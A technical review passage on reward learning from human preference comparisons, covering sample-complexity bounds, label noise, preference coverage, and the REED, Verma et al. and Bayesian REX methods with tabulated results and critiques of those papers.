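Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how close the fitted weights come to the true ones. They assume that the features are fixed, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their result depends on the *comparison matrix*

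$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. For any direction in the feature space, $\Sigma$ gives the average squared difference between the paired segments in that direction. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is this average for the direction that the comparisons test least.

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the fitted and the true weights. The proof has three steps:

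1. Moving the weights away from the true ones by $\Delta$ makes the average loss curve upwards by at least $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta/(2\kappa)$. Here $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over the comparisons, where $p$ is the predicted chance of an answer.
2. The loss has some slope even at the true weights, because people's answers are partly random. Each answer contributes a random term that is zero on average, so the terms largely cancel. Measured against $\Sigma$, the squared slope is of order $d/n$ for $d$ features, since every extra feature is one more direction in which chance can tilt the loss.
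3. The fitted weights minimise the loss, so they cannot lie further from the true weights than the point where the curvature cancels the slope.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}\;\le\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted score differences on the labelled pairs themselves. A policy needs scores for other steps too, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends the bound to any step:

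$$\big|\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)\big| = \big|\Delta^\top f(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lVert f(s,a)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}.$$

The possible error therefore grows with the square root of the number of features, halves when the number of labels quadruples, and rises as $\lambda_{\min}$ shrinks. For one-step decisions, Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can beat the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate on every problem, so the dependence on $d$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

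If some direction goes untested, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the last formula breaks down. The full version adds a small number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\big|\hat r-r^*\big| \;\le\; \frac{C\,\lVert f\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the right side never falls below $C\lVert f\rVert B$, however many labels people provide.

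Yang and colleagues use this result to bound the performance of their own method, but their proposition has $1/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda)$ where the steps of their proof give $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}$. The square root is almost certainly right. Making every feature ten times as large and every weight ten times as small changes no predictions, so it should not change the bound. It makes the feature vectors ten times as long and the eigenvalues a hundred times as large, and these changes cancel only with the square root. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 100 times smaller, the corrected bound requires about 100 times as many labels, while the printed one requires 10,000 times as many.

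The paper's bound then converts reward error into lost performance, but very loosely. The loss in value is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward error at any step, plus a term for imperfect pretraining that more labels cannot reduce. The discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count less, is 0.98 in most of the paper's tasks, so the multiplier is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 50. An error of 0.5 at a single step therefore makes the bound at least 50, which the loss could never exceed anyway.

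The factor $\kappa$ also makes the bound a poor guide to how many labels to collect. The number of labels grows with the square of $\kappa$, which is about 5 if the totals of paired segments never differ by more than 1, but about 150 if they can differ by 5. The bound is more useful for showing how the need for labels changes with the features and the choice of pairs.

### How much smaller is the problem?

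With the encoder of Kim and colleagues frozen, a weighted-sum head leaves 129 weights to fit instead of roughly 100,000. The theory does not show that the number of labels needed falls by the same factor of nearly 800. For reward models that are not weighted sums of fixed features, Zhu and colleagues obtained only a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as labels accumulate, and they leave a better bound as an open problem. A network trained entirely on labels therefore lacks a comparable guarantee, but this does not prove that it needs more labels, and large networks often predict well with far fewer examples than weights.

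Pretraining can expand the input rather than compress it. Yang and colleagues use 100 features for a simulated walker whose state has 24 numbers, and 100 for a point robot whose state has four. A weighted sum of the raw state would have far fewer weights to fit, but it would be a poor reward model for many tasks. For example, a user who wants a walking pace likes neither standing still nor running, and no single weight on speed can express that. A good encoder helps by producing features whose weighted sum comes close to expressing such a preference, so the reward model doesn't have to learn those features from labels.

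### Wrong labels

Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer at random with probability $e$, whatever the pair. If a careful labeller would choose A with probability $p$, the chance of recording A is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12 = (1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If each label is flipped with probability $e$, the difference between the probability that a label favors one trajectory and 1/2 is multiplied by $1-2e$. For close pairs, each label is about as random as before. The random error in an average of $n$ labels falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to make up for the smaller difference.

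That figure is a minimum, because flips add relatively much more randomness on pairs with a clear winner, where correct answers are almost always the same. The last column below applies the same reasoning to pairs on which a careful labeller would choose the same segment 95% of the time. Both columns assume that the reward model accounts for the error rate.

| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed, close pairs | Labels needed, clear pairs |
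|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 29 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 127 times |

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random guesses between two options. Half of those guesses would be correct, so about 5% of answers would be wrong, which corresponds to the first row.

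A frozen encoder can lower the number of clean labels a reward model needs, but it does not change these multipliers. Suppose a reward model needs 200 clean labels with the encoder and 1,000 without it. A flip rate of 20% raises these requirements to about 560 and 2,800 for close pairs. The saving grows from 800 labels to more than 2,200, although the ratio stays the same.

Freezing the encoder also limits the harm from a wrong label, because the label can change only the weights in the head. A large network trained on labels alone can change its features to fit individual mistakes, and those features then affect the scores of every other segment. The head can still fit wrong labels when labels are scarce. With 128 features, it can fit any pattern of answers to 128 comparisons, right or wrong, as long as their difference vectors are linearly independent. It has to average out mistakes only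 when there are many more labels than features.

For this reason, Kim and colleagues supplement the frozen encoder by grouping users who seem to have similar preferences and fitting one head per group. Each head then learns from many people's labels. But the grouping depends on the noisy labels, and a user placed in the wrong group gets a reward model fitted to other people's preferences.

Averaging helps only with errors that have no consistent direction, and the myopic scripted labeller consistently favours late steps. Suppose the robot leans over for the last ten steps of one 50-step segment, A, and the first 25 steps of another, B. A user who dislikes leaning should prefer A, but the myopic labeller prefers B every time it labels the pair, because it gives the last ten steps about 65% of the weight and the first 25 about 7%.

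How much this bias harms the reward model depends on the recordings. In steady walking, early and late steps are much alike, so the bias may largely cancel out. But if fast segments tend to begin with a burst of speed and end with a lean, the labels will consistently underweight speed and overpenalize leaning. More labels would only make the head converge more closely on those distorted weights, and even a perfect encoder would not correct them.

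### Two kinds of coverage

Unlabelled recordings can widen state-action coverage. If the robot has also walked on slopes and carpets, the encoder can learn accurate features there, and a weight learned from labels on flat ground is more likely to work there too. The bound above depends instead on preference coverage, because $\Sigma$ contains only labelled pairs. Those pairs may come from a small part of the recordings. In one set-up, Yang and colleagues train the encoder on 5 million recorded steps and build all their preference labels from 10,000 of them, or 0.2%.

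A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a perfect encoder gives two features, speed and tilt, and the user's true weights are +1 and −2. People have labelled 1,000 pairs. The segments in each pair differ by one unit of speed and have the same tilt, so every $x$ is $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1 and 0. Every prediction on the labelled data multiplies the tilt weight by zero, so tilt weights of −2, 0 and +2 all fit the labels equally well. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which would set the tilt weight to 0. Suppose a steady walk has speed 2 and tilt 0, and a lunge has speed 3 and tilt 1. The user would score the walk 2 and the lunge 1, but the reward model scores them 2 and 3, so the policy learns to lunge. Adding more unlabelled data of leaning robots would not change $\Sigma$.

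A few well-chosen labels would fix the problem. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs differed by one unit of tilt and not in speed, the eigenvalues would be 0.95 and 0.05. The standard error of the tilt weight would be about 0.44, small enough to distinguish a weight of −2 from 0. The standard error of the speed weight would rise only from 0.071 to 0.073.

Both features must vary, and not always in the same proportion. Suppose that whenever one segment is faster by 1, it also leans more by 0.25. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero again, and the labels determine only the combined effect, $1-2\times0.25=0.5$. Weights of +0.5 for speed and 0 for tilt would fit the labels perfectly, but so would 0 for speed and +2 for tilt, which would reward the robot for leaning.

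An untested direction can also be harmless. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first feature, but the choice between them doesn't depend on that weight because the feature is the same for both. The smallest eigenvalue can therefore overstate the harm from untested directions, since the labels only need to cover the directions in which the robot's possible policies differ.

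When they do not, a single wrong answer can outweigh many good ones. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice between four actions with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two bad actions. The other compares the action worth −1 with the action worth 0, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the labeller has a 27% chance of choosing the worse one. If that happens, the ordinary fit will often pick one of the two bad actions, because the other labels contain no information about the mistake. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels there are.

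Their remedy is a pessimistic method that scores each policy by the lowest value it would get under any weights compatible with the labels. In a simulation of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy improved steadily, while the ordinary one remained poor. In the walking example, pessimism would make the robot avoid leaning because leaning might be bad, but it would equally make the robot avoid an untested movement that the user would have liked.

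### Which pairs to label

Unlabelled recordings can't test a preference, but they can reveal which comparisons are missing. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for the pair with the largest value of

$$x^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x,$$

which is high when the segments differ in a direction that earlier pairs have barely tested. After 1,000 pairs that differ only in speed, this rule would ask about tilt next.

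Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a method that chooses every comparison before anyone gives a label. The robot first explores to learn a model of how its actions change its state. Software uses the model to predict the average features of different policies, picks the two policies whose difference in features is least covered by the comparisons chosen so far, adds that difference to the comparison matrix, and repeats. The robot then runs the chosen pairs of policies, and people judge all the resulting trajectories in one batch, so they don't have to wait while the robot trains.

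The number of labels this requires grows as

$$n \;\propto\; \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The earlier bound suggested growth in proportion to $d$, and the extra factor comes from coverage. If all the difference vectors have length 1, even a perfectly balanced set of comparisons has a smallest eigenvalue of only $1/d$. On this estimate, halving the number of features cuts the labels to a quarter, provided that the remaining features can still express the reward.

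The formula does not include the number of states or actions. Zhan and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one for problems with a finite list of states, where the number of labels also grew with the square of the number of states. In their method, the robot does that extra work by exploring, instead of people doing it by labeling. This is the clearest theoretical argument for separating what a robot can learn by itself from what it has to ask people. The argument assumes known features whose weighted sum is exactly the reward, and a pretrained encoder can only approximate such features.

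Choosing pairs without reference to the reward means the same trajectories can serve thirty users with different tastes, although each user still has to label them. But the method also uses labels on every direction in the feature space, including ones that no user cares about. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, can focus the labels on the current user's preferences, but more of those pairs will be nearly tied.

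The method also inherits the exponential growth of $\kappa$ with a trajectory's total reward. Zhan and colleagues offer a variant in which people compare two actions from the same state. The growth then depends on how much worse an action is than the best one, which is usually much smaller than a whole trajectory's reward. The variant assumes that people can judge what each action will lead to if the best possible behaviour follows, which seems unrealistic for motor torques.

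### Rewards outside the feature span

All of these results assume that the true reward lies in the *feature span*, the set of rewards expressible as weighted sums of the features. If it does not, no number of labels can recover it. Suppose the encoder discards floor colour, and the user wants the robot to keep off the white rug. Two segments that differ only in floor colour have identical features, so $x=0$ and the model always predicts a 50% chance for either answer.

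The missing feature can also distort what the head learns about the other features. If the rug lies where the robot usually turns, the head may learn to penalise turning because that would improve its predictions on the labelled pairs. The robot would then avoid turns even where there is no rug.

Yang and colleagues tested for this directly. They took 10,000 recorded steps from each of their simulated environments and fitted weighted sums of the frozen features to the true rewards. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0576. They describe these errors as extremely low, which is too generous for some tasks. The highest error was for a cheetah-like robot that has to walk. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error of 0.0576 corresponds to a typical error of 0.24 per step.

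The lowest errors are not conclusive either. They come from the maze, where the robot earns almost no reward except near the goal, so a model that always predicted zero would also have a tiny error. The lowest of all is for the bottom-right goal, where the method performed worst. Dividing each error by the variance of the reward would have made the results easier to interpret.

Widening the span requires more labels. Adding every square and pairwise product of 128 features would cover rewards such as energy use, which depends on torque times joint speed, but it would create 8,256 new features, about 65 times the original number. Even if the number of labels needed grew only in proportion to the number of features, it would rise by a similar factor. Letting the labels adjust the encoder widens the span more selectively, but it also lets wrong labels change the features.

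## What happens when the encoder is trained alongside the reward model?

Joint training alternately updates the same encoder with two losses, one from the preference labels and one from predicting what happens next in unlabelled trajectories. The best-documented version is Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED), which Metcalf and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. REED cut the number of labels needed several-fold on simulated walking and running. On robot-arm tasks, one version collapsed, and the other often did no better than a small change to the network's layout.

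### One round of REED

REED builds on PEBBLE and changes its reward model. One small network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third merges the two into joint features. The reward head is a single linear layer on those features.

The state needs its own encoder because self-prediction compares a prediction with the features of the next state. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) point out in an earlier workshop version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, that those features must not depend on the next action. The policy chooses that action, so the reward model would otherwise depend on the policy it evaluates.

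Training then runs in rounds:

1. The robot explores without labels for about 9,000 steps, as in PEBBLE, and stores every transition (a state, an action and the next state) in a buffer.
2. The encoder trains on transitions from the whole buffer. From the joint features, a linear layer predicts the next state's features, and either the cosine loss or the contrastive loss scores the prediction.
3. The reward model receives the updated encoder weights.
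4. Software picks the pairs of segments on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and the labeller compares them.
5. The reward model trains on the labels, which adjust both the linear reward head and the encoder.
6. The new reward model rescores the stored experience, and the policy trains on those scores until the next round begins at step 2.

Fifty comparisons of 50-step segments contain at most 5,000 steps. The robot records more than that before anyone labels anything, and the encoder trains on every recorded step. The encoder also trains (step 2) before the software chooses what to ask about (step 4), so by then it has already trained on the robot's latest movements.

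### Fewer labels for walking and running

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on three DeepMind Control tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with scripted labellers and 10 random seeds per condition. The table gives normalised returns with the oracle labeller, averaged over all of training. SURF and MRN also extend PEBBLE. SURF adds labels generated by the reward model, and MRN uses the policy's performance to update the reward model.

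| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, cosine | REED, contrastive | SURF | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.83 or 0.31 |
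| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The quadruped has double entries because the paper's main results table almost certainly swaps two scores. With 50 labels, the table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED, which is below plain PEBBLE, and 0.83 for MRN. The appendix instead gives contrastive REED 0.83, with the same standard deviation of 0.12 that the main table gives MRN. The abstract also reports 83% for REED, the text gives a range of 65–85%, and Metcalf and colleagues had already reported 0.83 ± 0.12 for contrastive REED in 2022. Correcting the swap raises contrastive REED's average over the ten conditions from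 0.64 to 0.69 and lowers MRN's from 0.57 to 0.52. MRN's corrected score is less certain than REED's because no second figure confirms the 0.31.

The appendix has another sign of careless copying. For walker-walk with 1,000 labels and quadruped-walk with 250, the cosine and contrastive versions have identical means and standard deviations for all six labellers. Separate training runs would not produce that, so at least one set of results is probably missing in each case. Neither case affects the results with 50 labels.

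With 50 labels on walker-walk, the cosine version leads PEBBLE by 0.45, more than five standard errors across seeds. With 500 labels, the lead is at most about two standard errors on walker-walk and cheetah-run, and the difference remains large only on the quadruped.

According to the paper's abstract, REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on all three tasks. Interpolating between PEBBLE's results in the appendix suggests that it would need roughly 650–950 labels to match 50-label REED on quadruped-walk, 300–370 on walker-walk and 175–200 on cheetah-run. REED's saving is therefore more than tenfold on quadruped-walk, six- or sevenfold on walker-walk and about fourfold on cheetah-run, where it is still useful.

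The effect also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. When Metcalf and colleagues added REED to the reimplemented 2017 method instead of PEBBLE, the score on quadruped-walk with 50 labels rose from 0.68 to at least 0.90. But the score fell from 0.93 to about 0.8 on walker-walk with 200 labels, and from 0.50 to 0.44–0.47 on cheetah-run with 50. They attribute the weaker results to slow learning, which leaves the buffer full of similar transitions. If that is right, an encoder trained alongside a poor policy has poor data to learn from, no matter how many training steps it gets.

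### Collapse and small gains with a robot arm

On Meta-World, the cosine version collapsed when the input was a list of state variables. According to Metcalf and colleagues in 2022, all Meta-World states already have a cosine similarity close to 1, so copying the current state predicts the next one almost perfectly. The 2023 paper instead describes a constant encoder that ignores actions, which loses the information about the state that a copy would keep. In both cases, the loss is near its minimum before the encoder has learned how actions change the scene.

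The contrastive version avoided collapse but gained little. On button press it beat PEBBLE with 2,500 labels, matched it with 10,000 and did worse than it with 20,000 (0.65 against 0.72). SURF did slightly better than REED in three of the four Meta-World conditions in the table. The workshop paper suggests this is because the state in Meta-World includes the position of the goal, which stays fixed within an episode and differs between episodes. The encoder can use the goal as a shortcut, as it could use floor colour in the walking example, and learn very little about the arm.

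With camera images instead of state variables, the cosine version did not collapse, and REED matched PEBBLE's performance with a quarter of the labels on some tasks. On the button press task, REED scored 0.35 with 5,000 labels, and PEBBLE scored 0.33 with 20,000. But many of the absolute scores from images are poor. On the sweep into task, no version scored above 0.12 with any number of labels.

### Is knowledge of dynamics the cause?

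REED adds a self-prediction loss to PEBBLE and also changes the network layout. To separate the two effects, Metcalf and colleagues ran PEBBLE with the new layout but without the loss. On walker-walk with 500 labels, the layout alone scored 0.68, below PEBBLE's 0.74 and well below REED's 0.86–0.90. On quadruped-walk it scored 0.63, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE and 1.10 for REED. The self-prediction loss clearly matters for these two tasks.

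Button press gives the opposite result:

| Labels, button press | PEBBLE | New layout only | New layout and contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

On button press, the layout alone beats full REED at every number of labels. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but all four favour the layout, and averaging over the six labellers gives the same ordering. On sweep into, which one does better varies with the number of labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the layout performs on a par with PEBBLE or slightly worse, but these figures don't show that. Any gain REED makes over PEBBLE on button press seems to come from encoding states and actions separately. The control doesn't cover cheetah-run or any condition with 50 labels, where REED's headline results are.

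A second control asks whether any self-supervised loss would do. It replaces next-state prediction with a task in which the encoder matches an image to a distorted copy of itself, so nothing in the task concerns what happens next. These are the results from camera images:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Distorted images | REED, cosine | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
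| Walker-walk | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah-run | 250 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On walker, learning dynamics helps more than training on distorted images, especially when labels are scarce. But on the quadruped with 500 labels, training on distorted images provides nearly the whole gain. On cheetah-run with 250 labels, it does better than cosine REED and as well as the contrastive version, although Metcalf and colleagues write that REED always does better. The comparison is also not quite equal, because the image task trains only the state encoder, while REED also trains the part that merges states with actions. Some of REED's lead could therefore come from training more of the reward model rather than from learning dynamics. This control exists only for images,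 while most of the evidence for REED comes from state variables, which have no direct equivalent of image distortion.

Two further experiments examined the reward model itself. With few labels, REED's scores for a fixed set of transitions changed less between updates than PEBBLE's did, which gives the policy a steadier target. With 500 or more labels, the difference mostly disappeared. Metcalf and colleagues then froze finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. Policies trained on REED's rewards generally did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, so the benefit doesn't come only from the policy and reward model influencing each other during training. On quadruped-walk with more than 200 labels, new policies even learned faster from REED's reward than from the true reward. On walker-walk, new policies usually did slightly worse than the policy from the original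 joint run, which suggests some overfitting to the transitions seen in that run.

### Results by type of labelling error

In Metcalf and colleagues' results with 50 labels, REED seems to help less when labels are wrong, although they describe its benefit as especially pronounced in that case. Each cell shows PEBBLE's score followed by the range for the two versions of REED.

| Labeller | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk |
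|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.21 → 0.62–0.66 | 0.35 → 0.63–0.70 | 0.38 → 0.65–0.83 |
| Stochastic | 0.18 → 0.48–0.54 | 0.24 → 0.46–0.66 | 0.36 → 0.56–0.62 |
| Myopic | 0.21 → 0.44–0.54 | 0.40 → 0.66–0.68 | 0.42 → 0.67–0.69 |
| Mistake | 0.22 → 0.44 | 0.26 → 0.51–0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47–0.49 |

REED helps with every labeller, but its average gain falls from about 0.37 with the oracle to 0.20 with the mistake labeller, which gets only about five of the 50 answers wrong.

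More labels don't reliably fix this. On quadruped-walk with 500 correct labels, both versions of REED score 1.10. With 2,000 labels from the mistake labeller, the cosine version scores 0.47, below PEBBLE's 0.55, and the contrastive version scores 0.70. By the earlier calculation, a 10% flip rate requires about four times as many labels for clear pairs, but that is far from enough here. One likely reason is that the calculation was for a reward model that accounts for the error rate, and REED's loss doesn't. Another is that labels still change the encoder, so a wrong one can distort the features.

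The results support the claim better for the stochastic labeller. On quadruped-walk with 1,000 of its labels, REED raises the score from 0.48 to between 0.83 and 1.0, whereas with the oracle the gain is smaller, from 0.86 to 1.1. Most of the stochastic labeller's errors fall on close pairs, where the wrong answer is nearly as good as the right one, whereas the mistake labeller is as likely to flip a comparison between a steady walk and a fall as one between two similar walks.

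### Shaping the features by distance in time

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, also train the features and the reward model together, but without predicting the next state. They take the last hidden layer of PEBBLE's reward model as the features $z$ and add a loss that ties distance in feature space to distance in time:

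$$L_{\text{dist}} = \Big(\lVert z(s_i)-z(s_j)\rVert^2-(j-i)\Big)^2,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are two states from the same trajectory. The number of steps between them depends on how the robot currently moves, so only the most recent trajectories count.

Temporal distance is poorly suited to steady walking. If the robot returns to nearly the same posture after a 25-step stride, the two states have nearly the same features, but the target for their squared distance is 25, which no encoder that receives only the posture can match.

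Their second loss uses unlabelled trajectories more directly, by assuming that a person would have preferred them. It takes an unlabelled trajectory, a preferred one and a rejected one, and lists the scores of each step by step. Training pulls the unlabelled list towards the preferred list and away from the rejected one. For one-step trajectories with scores $u$, $g$ and $b$, the usual form of this *triplet loss* is

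$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(0,\;(u-g)^2-(u-b)^2+m\big),$$

where $m$ is a margin. While the loss is above zero, its slope with respect to $u$ is $2(b-g)$. If the preferred step already scores higher than the rejected one, this slope is negative, so training raises $u$ by an amount that doesn't depend on what the unlabelled step contains. A fall gets the same push as a good stride. Verma and colleagues call the assumption optimistic, and early in training, when most of the robot's behaviour is bad, it must often be wrong.

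The method nevertheless did well on the two tasks Verma and colleagues tried. On quadruped-walk, with up to 1,000 oracle labels, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the combined losses reached about 980, the same level as a policy trained on the true reward. On sweep into, with up to 10,000 labels, the success rate was close to 100%. They compare this with about 75% for SURF, but they took that figure from SURF's paper and did not rerun the method. Each loss alone also beat PEBBLE on both tasks, and the two together did better than either.

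The quadruped result is surprising given the problem with repeated postures. Perhaps rough information about time is enough, or perhaps any extra loss on plentiful data keeps the reward model from overfitting. A control like REED's image control could help separate these explanations, but the experiments compare the two losses only with each other and with PEBBLE. The labeller also never errs, so the experiments don't show how the optimistic assumption would interact with wrong labels.

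### Later methods with world models

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, given the actions taken. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train one alongside the reward model but keep the two networks separate. They use the world model to estimate which steps in a segment mattered, a problem known as credit assignment. The world model is a transformer, so it gives each past step an attention weight when it predicts what comes next. They assume that the steps with high weights are the ones a person noticed.

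Let $\hat G$ be the reward model's total for a segment and $\alpha_t$ the attention weight of step $t$. An extra squared-error loss pulls each step's score towards $\alpha_t\hat G$. With a total of 6 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the targets are 3, 1.8 and 1.2. Attention weights are never negative, so every target has the same sign as the total. A stumble that strongly affects the rest of an otherwise good walk would therefore get a high positive target, and the preference loss would have to lower its score.

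Across five seeds, the method averaged a normalised success rate of 0.66 on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, and a normalised return of 0.59 on three DeepMind Control tasks, compared with 0.48. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of its labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. The policy learned nothing when the attention loss was weighted so heavily that it overwhelmed the preferences.

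In a comparison directly relevant to REED, Verma and Metcalf used the same window-opening task but replaced the attention loss with one that makes the reward model's features reflect the dynamics, by placing states close together when they lead to similar outcomes. This beat PEBBLE but not the attention method. The result supports the idea that features informed by dynamics help, on a robot-arm task where REED's own evidence is weak, and it suggests that better credit assignment can help more. It isn't independent confirmation, because Metcalf was also the lead author of REED. The comparison also covers only one task and does not include REED.

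*RENEW* (2026) reverses REED's direction by using preferences to train the world model. People judge which segment is more physically plausible. RENEW keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each segment's total reward with the log-probability that the world model assigns to the segment. The paper's example is a maze in which a faulty world model lets the agent pass through walls. Someone judging progress towards the goal might prefer the impossible shortcut, so ordinary preference labels could reinforce the fault. REED avoids this problem because its segments come from the simulator, but the concern would apply to a version that asked people to judge trajectories generated by a learned model.

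*Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests that switching losses can stall a reward model. In its experiments, a reward model learned first from demonstrations with a squared-error loss and then from preferences with cross-entropy. At the switch, after 400,000 steps, the gradient fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped improving. REED switches losses in every round, but its case is different because self-prediction never trains the reward head. Measuring REED's gradients at each switch would show whether a similar stall contributes to its weak results on Meta-World.

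## What happens when the encoder is frozen before any label is used?

Freezing the encoder protects its features from wrong labels, but it also stops correct labels from adding missing features. The evidence on this trade-off is mixed, and most of it comes from two methods. In Bayesian REX, features learned without labels were good enough in only two of five Atari games. In Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), a 2026 method for robots with many users, a pretrained encoder helped on all four simulated tasks, though only slightly on one.

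### Bayesian REX froze its encoder for speed

In 2019, Brown and Niekum trained a whole reward network on ranked recordings of Atari play, froze everything except its last layer, and then explored many settings of that layer. For some games, the resulting rewards ranked policies poorly. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings, and proposed self-supervised losses as a remedy.

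The 2020 version added those losses but kept the ranking loss as well. Its encoder was therefore frozen but not label-free, because the labels had already shaped the features. The method works in four steps:

1. Twelve recordings of a partly trained game-playing program, ranked by their true game score, provide 66 pairwise comparisons. The score itself is masked in the images.
2. An encoder with 64 output features trains on the sum of five losses: the four self-supervised ones described earlier and the ranking loss.
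3. The encoder freezes. Software adds up the features over each recording once, which gives 12 lists of 64 numbers.
4. A random walk explores the weights $w$ of a linear reward head. Each step proposes slightly different weights $w'$, rescales them to length 1 and accepts them with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid w')}{P(\text{labels}\mid w)}\right).$$

If the new weights make the 66 labels half as probable, the walk moves to them half the time. After many steps, the weights it visited form a sample of the reward functions that fit the labels. An extra rule excludes weights that give the worst recording a negative total.

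With the encoder frozen, each step takes little compute. Scoring the 12 recordings under new weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the encoder changed, it would have to process every frame again. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method had to train a policy for every proposed reward, which takes more than ten hours per sample in these games.

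The sampled reward functions also show how uncertain a policy's predicted return is. Brown and colleagues computed the return under each one and used the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that played properly. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the proper policy, so the cautious estimate ranked the proper policy higher.

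In Seaquest, the same check failed. The idle policy's 5th percentile was 842.5, compared with 25.3 for the best real player. It fell to −578 after Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of idling.

Preference coverage helps explain why one recording mattered so much. All 66 comparisons use the same 12 feature totals, and the differences between 12 vectors span at most 11 dimensions. With 64 weights to learn, the random walk therefore gets no information from the labels about at least 53 of the 64 directions. An extra recording can add only one dimension, but the one added here was very useful.

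### Self-supervised features alone failed in three games

Brown and colleagues also trained some encoders with only the ranking loss and others with only the self-supervised losses. The table gives the game scores of policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards.

| Game | Best recording | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised losses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 | 180 | 5,505 |
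| Breakout | 32 | 390 | 360 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 674 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 391 | 1,119 |

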